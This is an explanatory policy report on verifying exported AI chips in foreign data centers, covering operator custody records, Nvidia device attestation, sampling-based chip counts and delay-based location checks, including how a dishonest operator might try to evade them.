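# Operator Custody Combined with Chip Attestation and Location Verification in AI Data Centers Abroad

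## What do operator custody, chip attestation and location verification each establish?

The most advanced AI chips, which train and run large AI models, need a US license for export to much of the world. The licensing system is mainly meant to keep them from China. Its persistent problem is diversion, moving a chip, or control of it, to a place or party that its export authorization does not allow. One response is operator custody, in which the United States allows the export on the condition that a trusted company, usually a large American cloud firm, owns or runs the data center that holds the chips. Another response uses evidence from the chips, which can identify themselves cryptographically and whose reply times set a maximum on how far away they can be.

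Microsoft's data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are an example of operator custody. Microsoft says it used licenses from the Biden administration to build up computing power there equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In September 2025 it won licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of Nvidia's much newer GB300. The machines run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as open-source models, for government bodies, companies and consumers across the country. The two A100 figures measure computing power, not the number of chips. A GB300 has the computing power of several A100s, so the second figure represents well under 60,400 physical chips, and anyone checking the shipment would need that smaller number.

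### The parties

The chip designer, in this case Nvidia, matters long after the sale because it writes the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and vouches for the secret key inside each chip. The operator, in this case Microsoft, runs the data center. Operators often work in buildings owned by other companies. Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion* describes Microsoft getting 200 megawatts of new capacity through Khazna Data Centers, due to start coming online before the end of 2026. Khazna is a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42. S&P Global (2025) ranks it as the largest wholesale data-center provider in the UAE, with backing from G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

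The landlord in this case is therefore close to the host state (the country where the data center is located) and also to its tenant, since Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The host state has power over the site through its police, courts and electricity grid, and it has its own view of American rules. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, expects data centers on its soil to follow the US restrictions, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Other governments might not expect this, and Malaysia's position could change over the next ten years.

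Customers rent the computing power over a network and never touch a chip. They may have their headquarters in a third country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses chip exports and enforces the license conditions. Since July 2026, BIS has also let approved recipients, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, take chips into the UAE without a license, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. With or without a license, a verifier has to examine the evidence afterwards. The verifier could be BIS, the chip designer or an independent third party. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) lean towards private verifiers working alongside BIS, because the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. They also note that no system for accrediting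 such verifiers exists yet.

### What custody consists of, and the records it leaves

A trusted company that "has" the chips may have legal ownership, physical control or administrative control of them, and different parties can hold each. Legal ownership is title to the machines, which includes the right to sell them or pledge them to a bank. Physical control belongs to whoever can enter the data hall, open a rack and remove a server. Administrative control belongs to whoever holds the accounts and passwords used to configure the servers, update their software and decide whose programs run. An administrator can do all of this from another continent.

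Ownership, administration and physical control are commonly split between companies. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) covers projects where the data center owns the equipment and leases it to customers, and suggests that the lease specify who will gather the information exporters need for their licenses. In an arrangement like Microsoft's with Khazna, the cloud company would typically own and administer the servers. Physical control is less clear, because a wholesale provider supplies the building, power and cooling, and its technicians need access to make repairs. In other deals, a local firm is to be the trusted party. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025) reports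 that the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

The distinction matters because each part of custody allows a different kind of diversion. An owner can sell the machines to a shell company without moving them. A guard or technician can let some of them be smuggled out. An administrator can rent them to a barred customer, also without moving any chips.

A diligent operator keeps an inventory of chips by serial number and rack, and logs of who entered the hall and who signed in to the machines. It also verifies its customers' identity and ownership ("know your customer" checks) and reports periodically to the licensing agency. The export authorization determines how much of this the law requires. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a status for pre-approved data centers. Exporters can ship to such a site under one general authorization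 instead of many licenses, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains, and in exchange the site must meet physical security and cybersecurity standards. It must also report twice a year and keep inventory logs, as Avellar and Grunewald note, whereas the general export record-keeping rules do not require such logs. Companies can add duties by contract. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement, drafted in consultation with both governments, that covers physical security, export controls and customer checks, and Microsoft describes a compliance program built on auditing standards to carry it out.

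The operator produces all of this evidence. BIS holds license applications and export filings, but these record what has been shipped over the years and cannot show what is in the hall today. The law firm Morgan Lewis also warns data centers that a counterparty's signed certification may not outweigh other signs of a violation.

Inspection helps, but inspectors usually start from the operator's own inventory and walk through the operator's hall. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that were already gone.

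The worst case is operator collusion, in which the operator or people acting for it take part in a diversion or help conceal it. An honest operator can also be wrong. If a landlord's night shift swaps a few servers for dummies, the operator's inventory will still list the originals until someone inspects the hardware closely.

Custody is still a useful safeguard. A big American cloud company has assets, executives and future licenses within easy reach of US law, and its staff guard the data hall as well as document it. But an outsider who asks whether custody is working gets the answer from the company itself.

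### Evidence from the chips

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip that proves which chip it is and can report its firmware and settings. Each modern AI chip holds a device key, a secret cryptographic key unique to that chip and designed never to leave it. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and the chip signs it with the device key. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip designer. Because each challenge is new, nobody can reuse an old answer.

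The message may pass through equipment that the verifier has no reason to trust, including the host computer, which is the server that houses the AI chips and carries their communications. That equipment can block or delay the answer, but it cannot forge one without the key. Extracting the key would probably require an attack with physical access to the chip or its host computer. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, according to the company's documentation. A serial-number sticker, by contrast, can be forged with a printer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers as a first screen, then confirming with attestation of a powered-on chip.

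A signed answer doesn't show where the chip is, though, since a chip in Shenzhen signs just as well as one in Abu Dhabi. In ping-based location verification (also called delay-based), a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the challenge and times the signed answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip must be within a certain distance of the server. Transformer notes that satellite positioning signals, by contrast, are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

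The result is a circle around the landmark server. If the circle is small enough, it can rule out that a chip has gone to another country, but it normally cannot distinguish one building from its neighbor. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own for the Blackwell generation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes location verification among "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are functions embedded in AI hardware to serve a policy goal. These functions do not always require new chips, since a firmware update can sometimes build on existing security features.

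Without the signature, a fast reply would prove only that some device near the landmark server had answered. Both methods require the chip to be powered on and connected to a network, so neither can track a chip through a port or a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald consider this a real gap because neither method would detect a diversion in transit.

To interpret the answers, the verifier compares them with a chip registry, which lists exported chips with their identities, responsible owners and approved locations. Without a registry, the verifier may learn that a genuine chip is close to a landmark server in Abu Dhabi but not whether that chip was supposed to be there.

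### What a licensing agency needs to know

Avellar and Grunewald sort export verification by location, user and use. For a data center abroad, it helps to treat the chip count separately, because a site can be at the right address and still be missing a tenth of its chips. That gives four questions: how many of the exported chips are present, where they are, who controls them, and who they compute for.

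| Question | Operator custody | Attestation | Ping-based location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | Yes, from the operator's inventory | Yes, for chips that are switched on and answer | Only with attestation |
| Where are they? | Yes, from the operator's records | No | Yes, to within a radius, for chips that answer |
| Under whose control? | Yes, from contracts, staffing and access logs | In part: firmware and settings, but not who gives the orders | No |
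| For whom do they compute? | Yes, from customer checks | No | No |

Operator custody provides evidence for every row, but all of it comes from the operator. The chips provide evidence on fewer questions, but that evidence does not depend on the operator's honesty in the same way. A verifier can therefore check the number and location of chips by comparing the operator's inventory with the chips' signed replies. A reply is much better evidence than a missing one, because a chip that fails to respond may be broken, unplugged for maintenance, still in its crate or on its way to a buyer in China.

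Control is harder to check from outside. Attestation can show that a chip runs approved firmware, which would expose some kinds of tampering, but it can't show who holds the administrator's password. The signature would look the same whether that person was Microsoft's engineer or someone who had bribed him. The chip doesn't record who owns the machines either, yet ownership matters a good deal in law. When BIS extended license requirements to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026, it exempted transactions with qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting by the exporter, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

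The same rule has made the question about customers more pressing, because it requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go into any data center worldwide that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said this requirement is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting the same chips remotely in third countries.

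Hardware may one day help a little here. O'Gara and colleagues discuss mechanisms that would let a chip's owner prove how much computing a job used, or how many chips worked on it together, without revealing the job. Even a perfect report of this kind would not identify the client. A chip can be in the approved hall, run the approved firmware and respond to every challenge on time while its operator rents it to a company the rule was meant to exclude.

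## How can an outsider count the chips without relying on the operator?

If a cloud company reports 100,000 AI chips in a hall in Abu Dhabi, an outsider has two ways to check the figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares them for a possible treaty on AI. Inspectors can visit and count the chips, which requires no new technology but does require access to the site. Or the chips can attest over a network, which requires no visit but works only while each chip's device key stays secret. At a site this size, most of the chips have to be counted over the network, because at eight chips to a server, inspectors would have to open 12,500 servers to see them all.

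### From the device key to a signed reply

The chip signs with its device key, the private half of a key pair. Anyone with the matching public half can check the signature but cannot produce one. The chip designer issues a certificate for each chip, a signed file confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine product. Someone could fake a certificate too, so Nvidia links each one through a chain of further certificates to its own master certificate. According to Nvidia's guide to device attestation, the company provides its attestation certificates through a public web service, so a verifier can get them without going through the operator.

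To start a check, the verifier sends a random number, called a challenge, to the host computer. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, describes the next steps for a Hopper-generation chip such as the H100. Software on the host passes the request to the driver, the program through which the host controls the chip. The driver passes it to a small processor on the chip, which returns signed measurements. These are digital fingerprints of the driver and firmware, which change if the files change.

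The verifier now has a signed report and can check that:

1. The certificates lead back to Nvidia, none has expired, and Nvidia has revoked none of them.
2. The signature matches the public key in the chip's certificate.
3. The report contains the random number that the verifier has just sent.
4. The fingerprints match Nvidia's reference values for genuine firmware and drivers.
5. The chip appears in the chip registry, under this operator and this site.

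Nvidia can do every step except the registry check. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that examines a chip's evidence and returns the result in a signed token. The service issues one token for the whole request and another for each device, so a server with eight chips yields eight identities as well as an overall result. The registry check would need a registry, which Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create.

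Nvidia offers its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) to organizations that want to check their own hardware. In the sample code in Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, a program collects evidence from the chip and submits it for checking, which is enough for that purpose. A verifier who doubts the operator has to choose a new random number itself for each count and reject any token from the service that contains a different one. Otherwise the operator could collect a token for every chip, sell some of the chips, and present the old tokens at the next count.

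The verifier still has to trust Nvidia, which certifies the keys and supplies the reference values. It can reduce this dependence, but not remove it, by checking the signatures on its own computers instead of accepting the cloud service's result. If Nvidia certified a key that belonged to no real chip, an outsider could not tell.

### What the reply reports and leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of a token for a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI work. The token contains the hardware model, a unique identifier for the chip, the driver version and the version of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the chip. It also shows the results of the certificate and fingerprint checks, and whether the random number in the report matched the one supplied. Two other fields show whether secure boot, which blocks unapproved firmware at startup, is on and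 whether the chip's debugging facilities are enabled. A verifier would want debugging off because it might help someone tamper with the chip.

The token has no field for the chip's location, its owner, the customer who rents it or the program it runs, and it doesn't give the number of other chips in the building. A full set of valid replies would establish that a certain number of genuine Nvidia chips, with genuine firmware, were working when the verifier asked. Any other information has to come from the registry or another source.

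One of the list's checks covers only the Ampere and Hopper generations, which include the A100 and the H100, but the GB300s that Microsoft won export licenses for belong to the later Blackwell generation. Nvidia's device attestation guide refers to Grace-Blackwell systems, so the approach seems to apply to them too. A verifier should still confirm which fields the newer chips report before writing those fields into a license condition.

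When someone uses the cloud service, Nvidia collects their IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify each chip, according to its privacy notice. Nvidia may therefore already have a partial list of working chips and the network addresses they use. But an IP address is weak evidence of a chip's location, because an operator can route its traffic through a server in another country.

All these messages pass through the operator's host computers and network. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names blocking and spoofing as the two ways to attack a chip's reports. Only blocking is easy here, because the operator cannot forge a reply without the device key.

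The operator can therefore make the count too low but has great difficulty making it too high, whereas it can add a chip to an inventory with a few keystrokes. This makes the count useful for checking an operator that has sold some of its chips and wants to report more than it has.

### Turning replies into a count

The count starts with the registry, which must link the serial number on each chip's export papers to the identity in its certificate. Ideally, the chip designer supplies this link and it is recorded before the chip ships, because an operator that enrolled its own chips after delivery could leave out the ones it meant to sell.

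Suppose the registry lists 100,000 chips for the hall in Abu Dhabi. The verifier sends each chip its own random number, collects replies for an hour and discards any with a bad signature. It then uses the chips' certificates to count distinct device keys, without seeing the private keys. An operator could make one chip answer a thousand times, but those answers would all come from the same key and count once. Suppose 98,900 of the listed chips answer and 1,100 do not.

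The one-hour window turns the count into a snapshot. Over a month, an operator could let a chip answer on the first day and ship it out on the second, or bring chips back from elsewhere for their turn. In an hour it can do neither. The window should open without notice, and it should open at the same time for all the operator's sites. (This has nothing to do with location, for which the verifier times replies in thousandths of a second.)

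The verifier can now conclude that at least 98,900 of the listed chips exist and work. Some or all of the other 1,100 may be in the hall but switched off.

A site can also hold more chips than the count shows, because the verifier only challenges chips it knows about, through a network the operator controls. If the operator has another 5,000 chips that it bought from a smuggler and never declared, it can keep them off the network the verifier reaches, and the count will not change. Attestation is therefore a good way to check whether exported chips have gone missing, but a poor way to check whether a site exceeds a limit on its total computing power.

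The wiring inside a server might expose a few undeclared chips. Nvidia's larger servers connect their GPUs through switch chips that can also attest, and Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional field for a switch's links to GPUs. If a switch reported links to eight GPUs and only seven had attested, the verifier would have reason to investigate. This method fails if the whole server is undeclared. It is more reliable to track chips from the start. Scher and Thiergart recommend locating them early, for instance by monitoring the factories that make them, and keeping them under observation from then on. A registry that began with production would at least show that 5,000 chips were missing from another site, even if nobody knew they were at this one.

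### Why chips fall silent

A missing reply often has an innocent cause, and sometimes that cause lies outside the chip. Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's, and Intel warns that its service returns no token if Nvidia's is unavailable. The random number may also expire during a long delay, before the check is complete.

Faults are routine in large fleets. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) point out that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. The best figures for a verifier come from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 895 days of records for 448 A100s and 146 days for 608 H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

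Servers with A100s were available about 99.4% of the time and servers with H100s about 99.3%. At those rates, 600 to 700 of every 100,000 chips would be out of service at any moment. The number failing to answer a challenge would probably be lower, because the figures are based on the assumption that every critical error takes a server out of service, and a server that is closed to new jobs may still be able to answer. Even so, an operator that had sold 500 chips could blame ordinary faults for the missing answers, and one round of challenges would not prove it wrong.

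Several rounds of checks would work much better than one. Cui and colleagues found that staff returned failed A100 servers to use in 0.88 hours on average and H100 servers in 2.2 hours, though one H100 server took about 19 hours. Most chips that don't respond on Monday because of a fault should therefore respond on Tuesday, when a different few hundred will be down, but a chip that someone has sold will still not respond. The verifier should keep a list of the keys that have been missing from every recent round, and give much less weight to any one day's total. IAPS also treats chips that never report, or that stop reporting, as suspicious.

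Spares will stay on that list unless someone switches them on. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s at once, and found that keeping it running 99.9% of the time would take 31 extra chips, about 5%. At the same ratio, a job on 100,000 chips would need about 5,000 spares, though the ratio may not hold exactly at that scale. Spares that are installed and running can respond like any other chip. A license could require the operator to connect the rest for each count, or to store them where an inspector can see them.

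Other chips fail permanently. During the study, the center replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. Avellar and Grunewald put the yearly replacement rate at about 0.45% across all 1,056 chips. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year, or roughly nine a week.

With only six replacements, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.16% to 1% a year, or between 160 and nearly 1,000 chips out of 100,000. The rate was about 0.8% for the H100s and 0.4% for the A100s, but the H100 figure is based on only two replacements. The study also leaves out the testing period before the A100 system opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced a good deal of hardware. A newly built data center is therefore likely to have more dead chips in its first months.

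The failure rate can still help a verifier check the operator's reported losses. For an operator with 100,000 chips, writing off 450 in a year is consistent with the Illinois figures, but writing off 3,000 would need an explanation. An operator could probably still sell a hundred healthy chips a year and report them as failures without making the total look unusual. Attestation can't rule this out, because a dead chip may be unable to sign anything. The verifier needs to see the failed chip or get confirmation from Nvidia that the company received it.

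### Physical spot checks

An inspector can examine a chip even when it is switched off and cannot answer an attestation challenge. Checking every chip by hand would take too long, but checking a random sample can reveal a large loss with little work.

Let *N* be the number of chips on the registry for the site, *m* the number missing and *n* the number that inspectors draw at random. Any one missing chip has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *m* escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*, which gives:

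Chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*

The true chance is slightly higher, because the sample has a fixed size and each missing chip that escapes it leaves a little more room for the others. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula rearranges to *n* = *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)). With 100,000 chips on the registry, the results are:

| Chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
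|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 500 | 597 | 917 |
| 100 | 2,951 | 4,501 |
| 10 | 25,887 | 36,904 |

Inspectors need to examine only 0.6% of the fleet to catch a loss of 500 chips, but more than a quarter of it to catch a loss of ten. The sample size in the 95% column is roughly three times *N*/*m*. It depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing and very little on the size of the site. If 0.5% are missing, a site with a million chips needs a sample of 599, almost the same as a site with 100,000.

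Inspectors can also spread the work over several visits. If 500 chips are missing, a sample of 200 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Four such visits, each with a new random sample, raise the chance to about 98%.

Inspectors have to select individual chips at random, though in practice they will be tempted to select servers. A thief would probably take whole servers, since they are easier to resell. If 500 chips were taken in about 63 eight-chip servers, opening 75 random servers and checking all 600 chips inside would give only a 32% chance of finding a gap. The inspectors would have checked about the right number of chips, but in too few servers. They would need to visit about 580 servers, and checking one chip in each would then be nearly as good as checking all eight.

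The formula assumes that the operator can neither predict the sample nor fake the chips in it. The verifier should therefore draw the sample from the registry, not from the operator's inventory, and reveal each choice only when the inspector is ready to walk to the rack. With a week's notice, an operator could borrow the right chips back. An operator could also install dummies, like the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case. If half of the dummies pass inspection, the sample has to double, from 597 to about 1,195. Challenging each selected chip while the inspector watches would make dummies much harder to pass off.

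The formula also depends on an up-to-date registry. If the operator had replaced 450 chips over the past year without anyone recording it, a sample of 597 would include two or three of them on average. If 500 chips had been stolen, the sample would include about three of those. The inspectors couldn't tell unrecorded replacements from theft, so prompt reporting of replacements matters as much as the size of the sample.

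Avellar and Grunewald suggest a version without inspectors. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the chips' owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The tight deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip back from another country. They argue that this would add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centers already make, which is true of a few dozen requests a year. But a sample of 597 is larger than the roughly 450 chips that a site with 100,000 would normally replace in a year, and embassy staff would have to store and test all 597.

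It makes more sense to aim physical checks at the chips that have not responded. In the example, there were 1,100 of these. If 500 were missing, a random sample of five unresponsive chips would have a better than 95% chance of including a missing one. If 100 were missing, the sample would need about 31 chips for the same chance. Inspectors could also ask the operator to produce all 1,100, or to account for each with a repair or return record. This approach works only if the other 98,900 chips are in the hall, which their signatures cannot prove. The operator could have forwarded some of the challenges to chips in another country and returned valid replies.

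## How can a chip's location be checked when the operator controls the network?

An operator with chips in Shenzhen can forward them a challenge from Abu Dhabi and return a valid signature, but the distance delays the reply. The cities are about 6,000 km apart, and light takes about 40 milliseconds (ms) to travel that distance both ways. If a landmark server in Abu Dhabi receives a signed reply 10 ms after sending the challenge, the chip that signed it is not in Shenzhen, whatever the operator has done to the network.

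### From reply time to distance

The landmark server records when it sends the challenge and when the signed reply arrives. Let *t* be the difference in milliseconds. The signal has gone out and come back in that time, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in *t*/2. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, which gives:

Distance ≤ 300 × *t*/2 = 150*t* km

Light travels at about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary glass fiber, which is slower than in a vacuum, so a reply after *t* ms would put the chip at most about 100*t* km away. A reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 750 km assuming vacuum speed, or within 500 km assuming fiber speed.

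A verifier facing a rich and determined operator should calculate the chip's maximum distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, because no link can beat it. Most internet traffic runs through fiber, which is slower, but the operator chooses the route and could use microwave links or laser links between satellites, which carry signals at close to the vacuum speed. With a good enough link, an operator could keep a chip 700 km away and still answer within 5 ms. A verifier who assumed fiber speed would wrongly place that chip within 500 km.

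The assumed signal speed can change which locations are ruled out. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark server in Osaka, with a one-way travel time of 4.665 ms. At fiber speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. At vacuum speed, the limit is about 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai.

The stricter rule fails to clear the chip in this example even though the chip is where it should be. IAPS tried the vacuum figure on real ping times and thought such failures might occur in more than half of cases. The best remedy is a closer landmark server. One in Tokyo would get replies fast enough to clear the chip comfortably using the vacuum figure.

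### Signing time and extra landmark servers

The reply time includes the time the chip takes to sign as well as the signal's travel time. If the verifier treats all of it as travel, the distance limit is still valid, but every millisecond of signing adds 150 km to it. Suppose the chip spends 3 ms of a 5 ms reply signing. The signal traveled for 2 ms, so the chip is within 300 km, but the verifier's limit is 750 km.

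The verifier could subtract the signing time, but no more than the chip is certain to need. If it subtracts 3 ms and the operator has found a way to make the chip sign in 2 ms, the chip could be 450 km away when the calculated distance is 300 km. Unless the chip designer can guarantee a minimum signing time, it is safer to subtract nothing.

Congestion and detours also add delay, so a later design from IAPS has each landmark server measure the delay repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep only the fastest reply. This is sound because only a nearby chip can reply quickly, whatever the cause of the slower replies.

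More landmark servers narrow the area further, because the chip must lie inside every circle. If two servers are 1,000 km apart and the chip must be within 600 km of each, the circles are each 1,200 km across but overlap in a lens only 200 km wide and about 660 km long. A third server, off to one side, could shorten the lens.

### What the operator can do to the timing

The operator can easily delay a reply. If it turns a 5 ms reply into an 8 ms one, the chip's maximum possible distance grows from 750 km to 1,200 km. This doesn't help an operator trying to prove that the chip is nearby.

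Delay is more useful against systems that estimate a position instead of setting a limit. These systems learn how long replies usually take over known distances, then calculate the chip's most likely location. They can be quite accurate when nobody is cheating. The later IAPS design cites work by Kohls and Diaz (2022) that achieved a median error under 100 km. But an operator can move the estimate by delaying its replies to some servers more than others. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues (2010) showed that added delay could shift an apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

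IAPS suggests setting a hard time limit for the chip's reply. If the reply arrives in time, the verifier can rule out the forbidden area. If it arrives late, the verifier learns nothing about the chip's location and needs other evidence. Replies can be very late even when nobody deliberately delays them. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Based only on the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply that took 356 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth.

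IAPS also suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual reply time, which may mean someone has moved it. An operator could defeat this by delaying every reply from the first day. If its chips in Abu Dhabi always answered in 14 ms, it could later move them several hundred kilometers and shorten the delay to keep the reply time the same. An export license could prevent this by setting a tight limit on reply time from the start, such as 1 ms to a landmark server in the same city.

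Making replies faster is harder, but an operator can do it up to a point. Ordinary internet traffic takes roundabout routes. In one of IAPS's examples, data travels 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are 7,500 km apart. An operator can lease dark fiber (unused strands in existing cables) to send its traffic more directly. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad, in Russia, and Gdansk, in Poland, would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone hiding a large number of chips.

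A direct line of this kind can fool a system whose distance estimates are calibrated on ordinary internet traffic. It cannot beat the fiber limit, because the signal still travels through glass. Radio or satellite links might beat the fiber limit but could not beat the vacuum limit.

### Easy and hard places

Whether a time limit is practical depends on how far the landmark server is from the place the verifier wants to rule out. The table lists the longest reply time that would still rule out that place, which is the approximate straight-line distance divided by 150.

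| Landmark server in | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest useful reply time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | China | 2,370 km | 15.8 ms |
| Singapore | China (Hainan) | 1,970 km | 13.1 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | Iranian mainland | 230 km | 1.5 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.67 ms |
| Singapore | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 23 km | 0.15 ms |

Timing checks can easily tell the Gulf from China, which is also the most valuable distinction because the export rules are mainly about China. A chip in Abu Dhabi could spend several milliseconds signing, send its reply by a poor route and still answer within 15 ms, which is too fast for a reply from China. Iran is much harder to rule out because it is just across the water.

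Singapore and Johor, the Malaysian state next door, are harder still to tell apart. Both now host data centers, and a license to put chips in one does not necessarily allow them in the other. A landmark server in central Singapore could easily rule out Hainan, but to exclude the city of Johor Bahru it would need a reply within about 0.15 ms. A chip that took even 1 ms to sign would miss that limit even from the next room.

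Verifying which building a chip is in is harder still. At the speed of light in a vacuum, an extra kilometer adds less than seven microseconds to a round trip, so small timing variations inside the host computer would hide the difference between neighboring data centers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a Tech Times report, gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

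For sites near a border, IAPS suggests in its later design adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. The operator would have to install an antenna. Authentication makes it hard to forge a signal, but IAPS warns that replaying a real one might still work, and the operator would control the antenna's cable. An inspector is probably better for confirming that a chip is in a particular building.

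### Can a dishonest party prove where it is?

Cryptographers studied this problem long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. They call the party whose distance is in question the prover. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), Stefan Brands and David Chaum considered an impostor who stands near the verifier and relays messages to a genuine prover far away, much as an operator might relay challenges from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen. Their protocol works roughly like this:

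1. The prover chooses a string of secret random bits and commits to them, meaning that it sends a sealed version it cannot change later.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The prover compares it with its next secret bit and immediately answers 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The verifier times the answer, and the two repeat this many times.
3. The prover opens the sealed bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

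An impostor who waits for the real prover's answer will reply too late, so they have to guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right in each round. Over 20 rounds, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million.

The protocol also solves the problem of signing time, because the timed part involves only a comparison of two bits and the slow signature comes afterwards. Internet traffic moves in packets, so a chip would send a longer prepared answer instead of a single bit, but the principle would be the same. The current attestation procedure for Nvidia's chips puts the challenge into a report and signs the report before replying, so this version would probably need new firmware.

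Brands and Chaum's protocol fails if the prover helps the impostor. A distant prover could give its secret bits to an accomplice beside the verifier, let the accomplice answer on time, and sign the record later. An operator would do this if it had the secret bits, but the chip generates them and keeps them inside. As long as its firmware is genuine, the chip behaves as an honest prover even when the operator is dishonest, so the protocol works.

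*Position Based Cryptography* (2009), by Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky, shows that someone with no secret key, whose only credential is their location, cannot prove their position if several cheaters could be working together. This holds even if the cheaters have limited computing power.

To see why, imagine several verifiers surrounding the place where the prover claims to be. Nobody is at that place, but a cheater stands on the straight line between it and each verifier. Each cheater intercepts the nearest verifier's message and sends copies to the other cheaters. Once they have all the messages, each cheater can work out an honest prover's answer and send it to the nearest verifier. The messages travel no farther than they would if they passed through the claimed place, so every reply arrives on time.

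The paper shows that its impossibility result can be avoided if the verifiers can broadcast more information than the cheaters can store. A simpler way to avoid it with AI chips is to give each chip a secret key that nobody can copy. The attack requires every cheater to be able to compute the honest answer, which is impossible without the key. A computer in Abu Dhabi can receive the challenge, but only the chip can sign it, so the challenge has to travel to the chip.

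A copied key would defeat the location check, because the operator could put a device holding the copy beside the landmark server and send the real chip anywhere. Fast replies from the same key in two distant cities at once might reveal the copying, but the operator could avoid this by using the copy only where the chip was supposed to be.

To guard against copied keys, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of its key. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. For location checks, a fingerprint would also need to be hard to imitate, since the operator could otherwise place a device that mimics it near the landmark server, just as they could with a copied key.

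### Where to put landmark servers, and whom to trust with them

IAPS estimates that checking worldwide that chips are outside restricted countries would take at most several dozen landmark servers. A few could cover each region far from China and Russia, while East Asia and Eastern Europe would need closer to one per major city. Straight-line distance is a poor guide to placement because some internet providers send even domestic traffic through another country. The later IAPS design therefore recommends placing landmarks in data centers that connect directly to the chip users' internet providers.

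A closer server gives a tighter limit on how far away the chip could be, but it may also be easier for the operator or the host state to reach. The limit would be tightest with a server inside the building being checked, where the operator's staff could tamper with it.

The verifier's conclusions all depend on the server's clock being accurate and the server being where the verifier thinks it is. Someone who controlled the server could report a time of 1 ms when the true time was 40 ms. They could also move the server, for example to Shenzhen. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that IAPS cites, manipulating a third of the landmark servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

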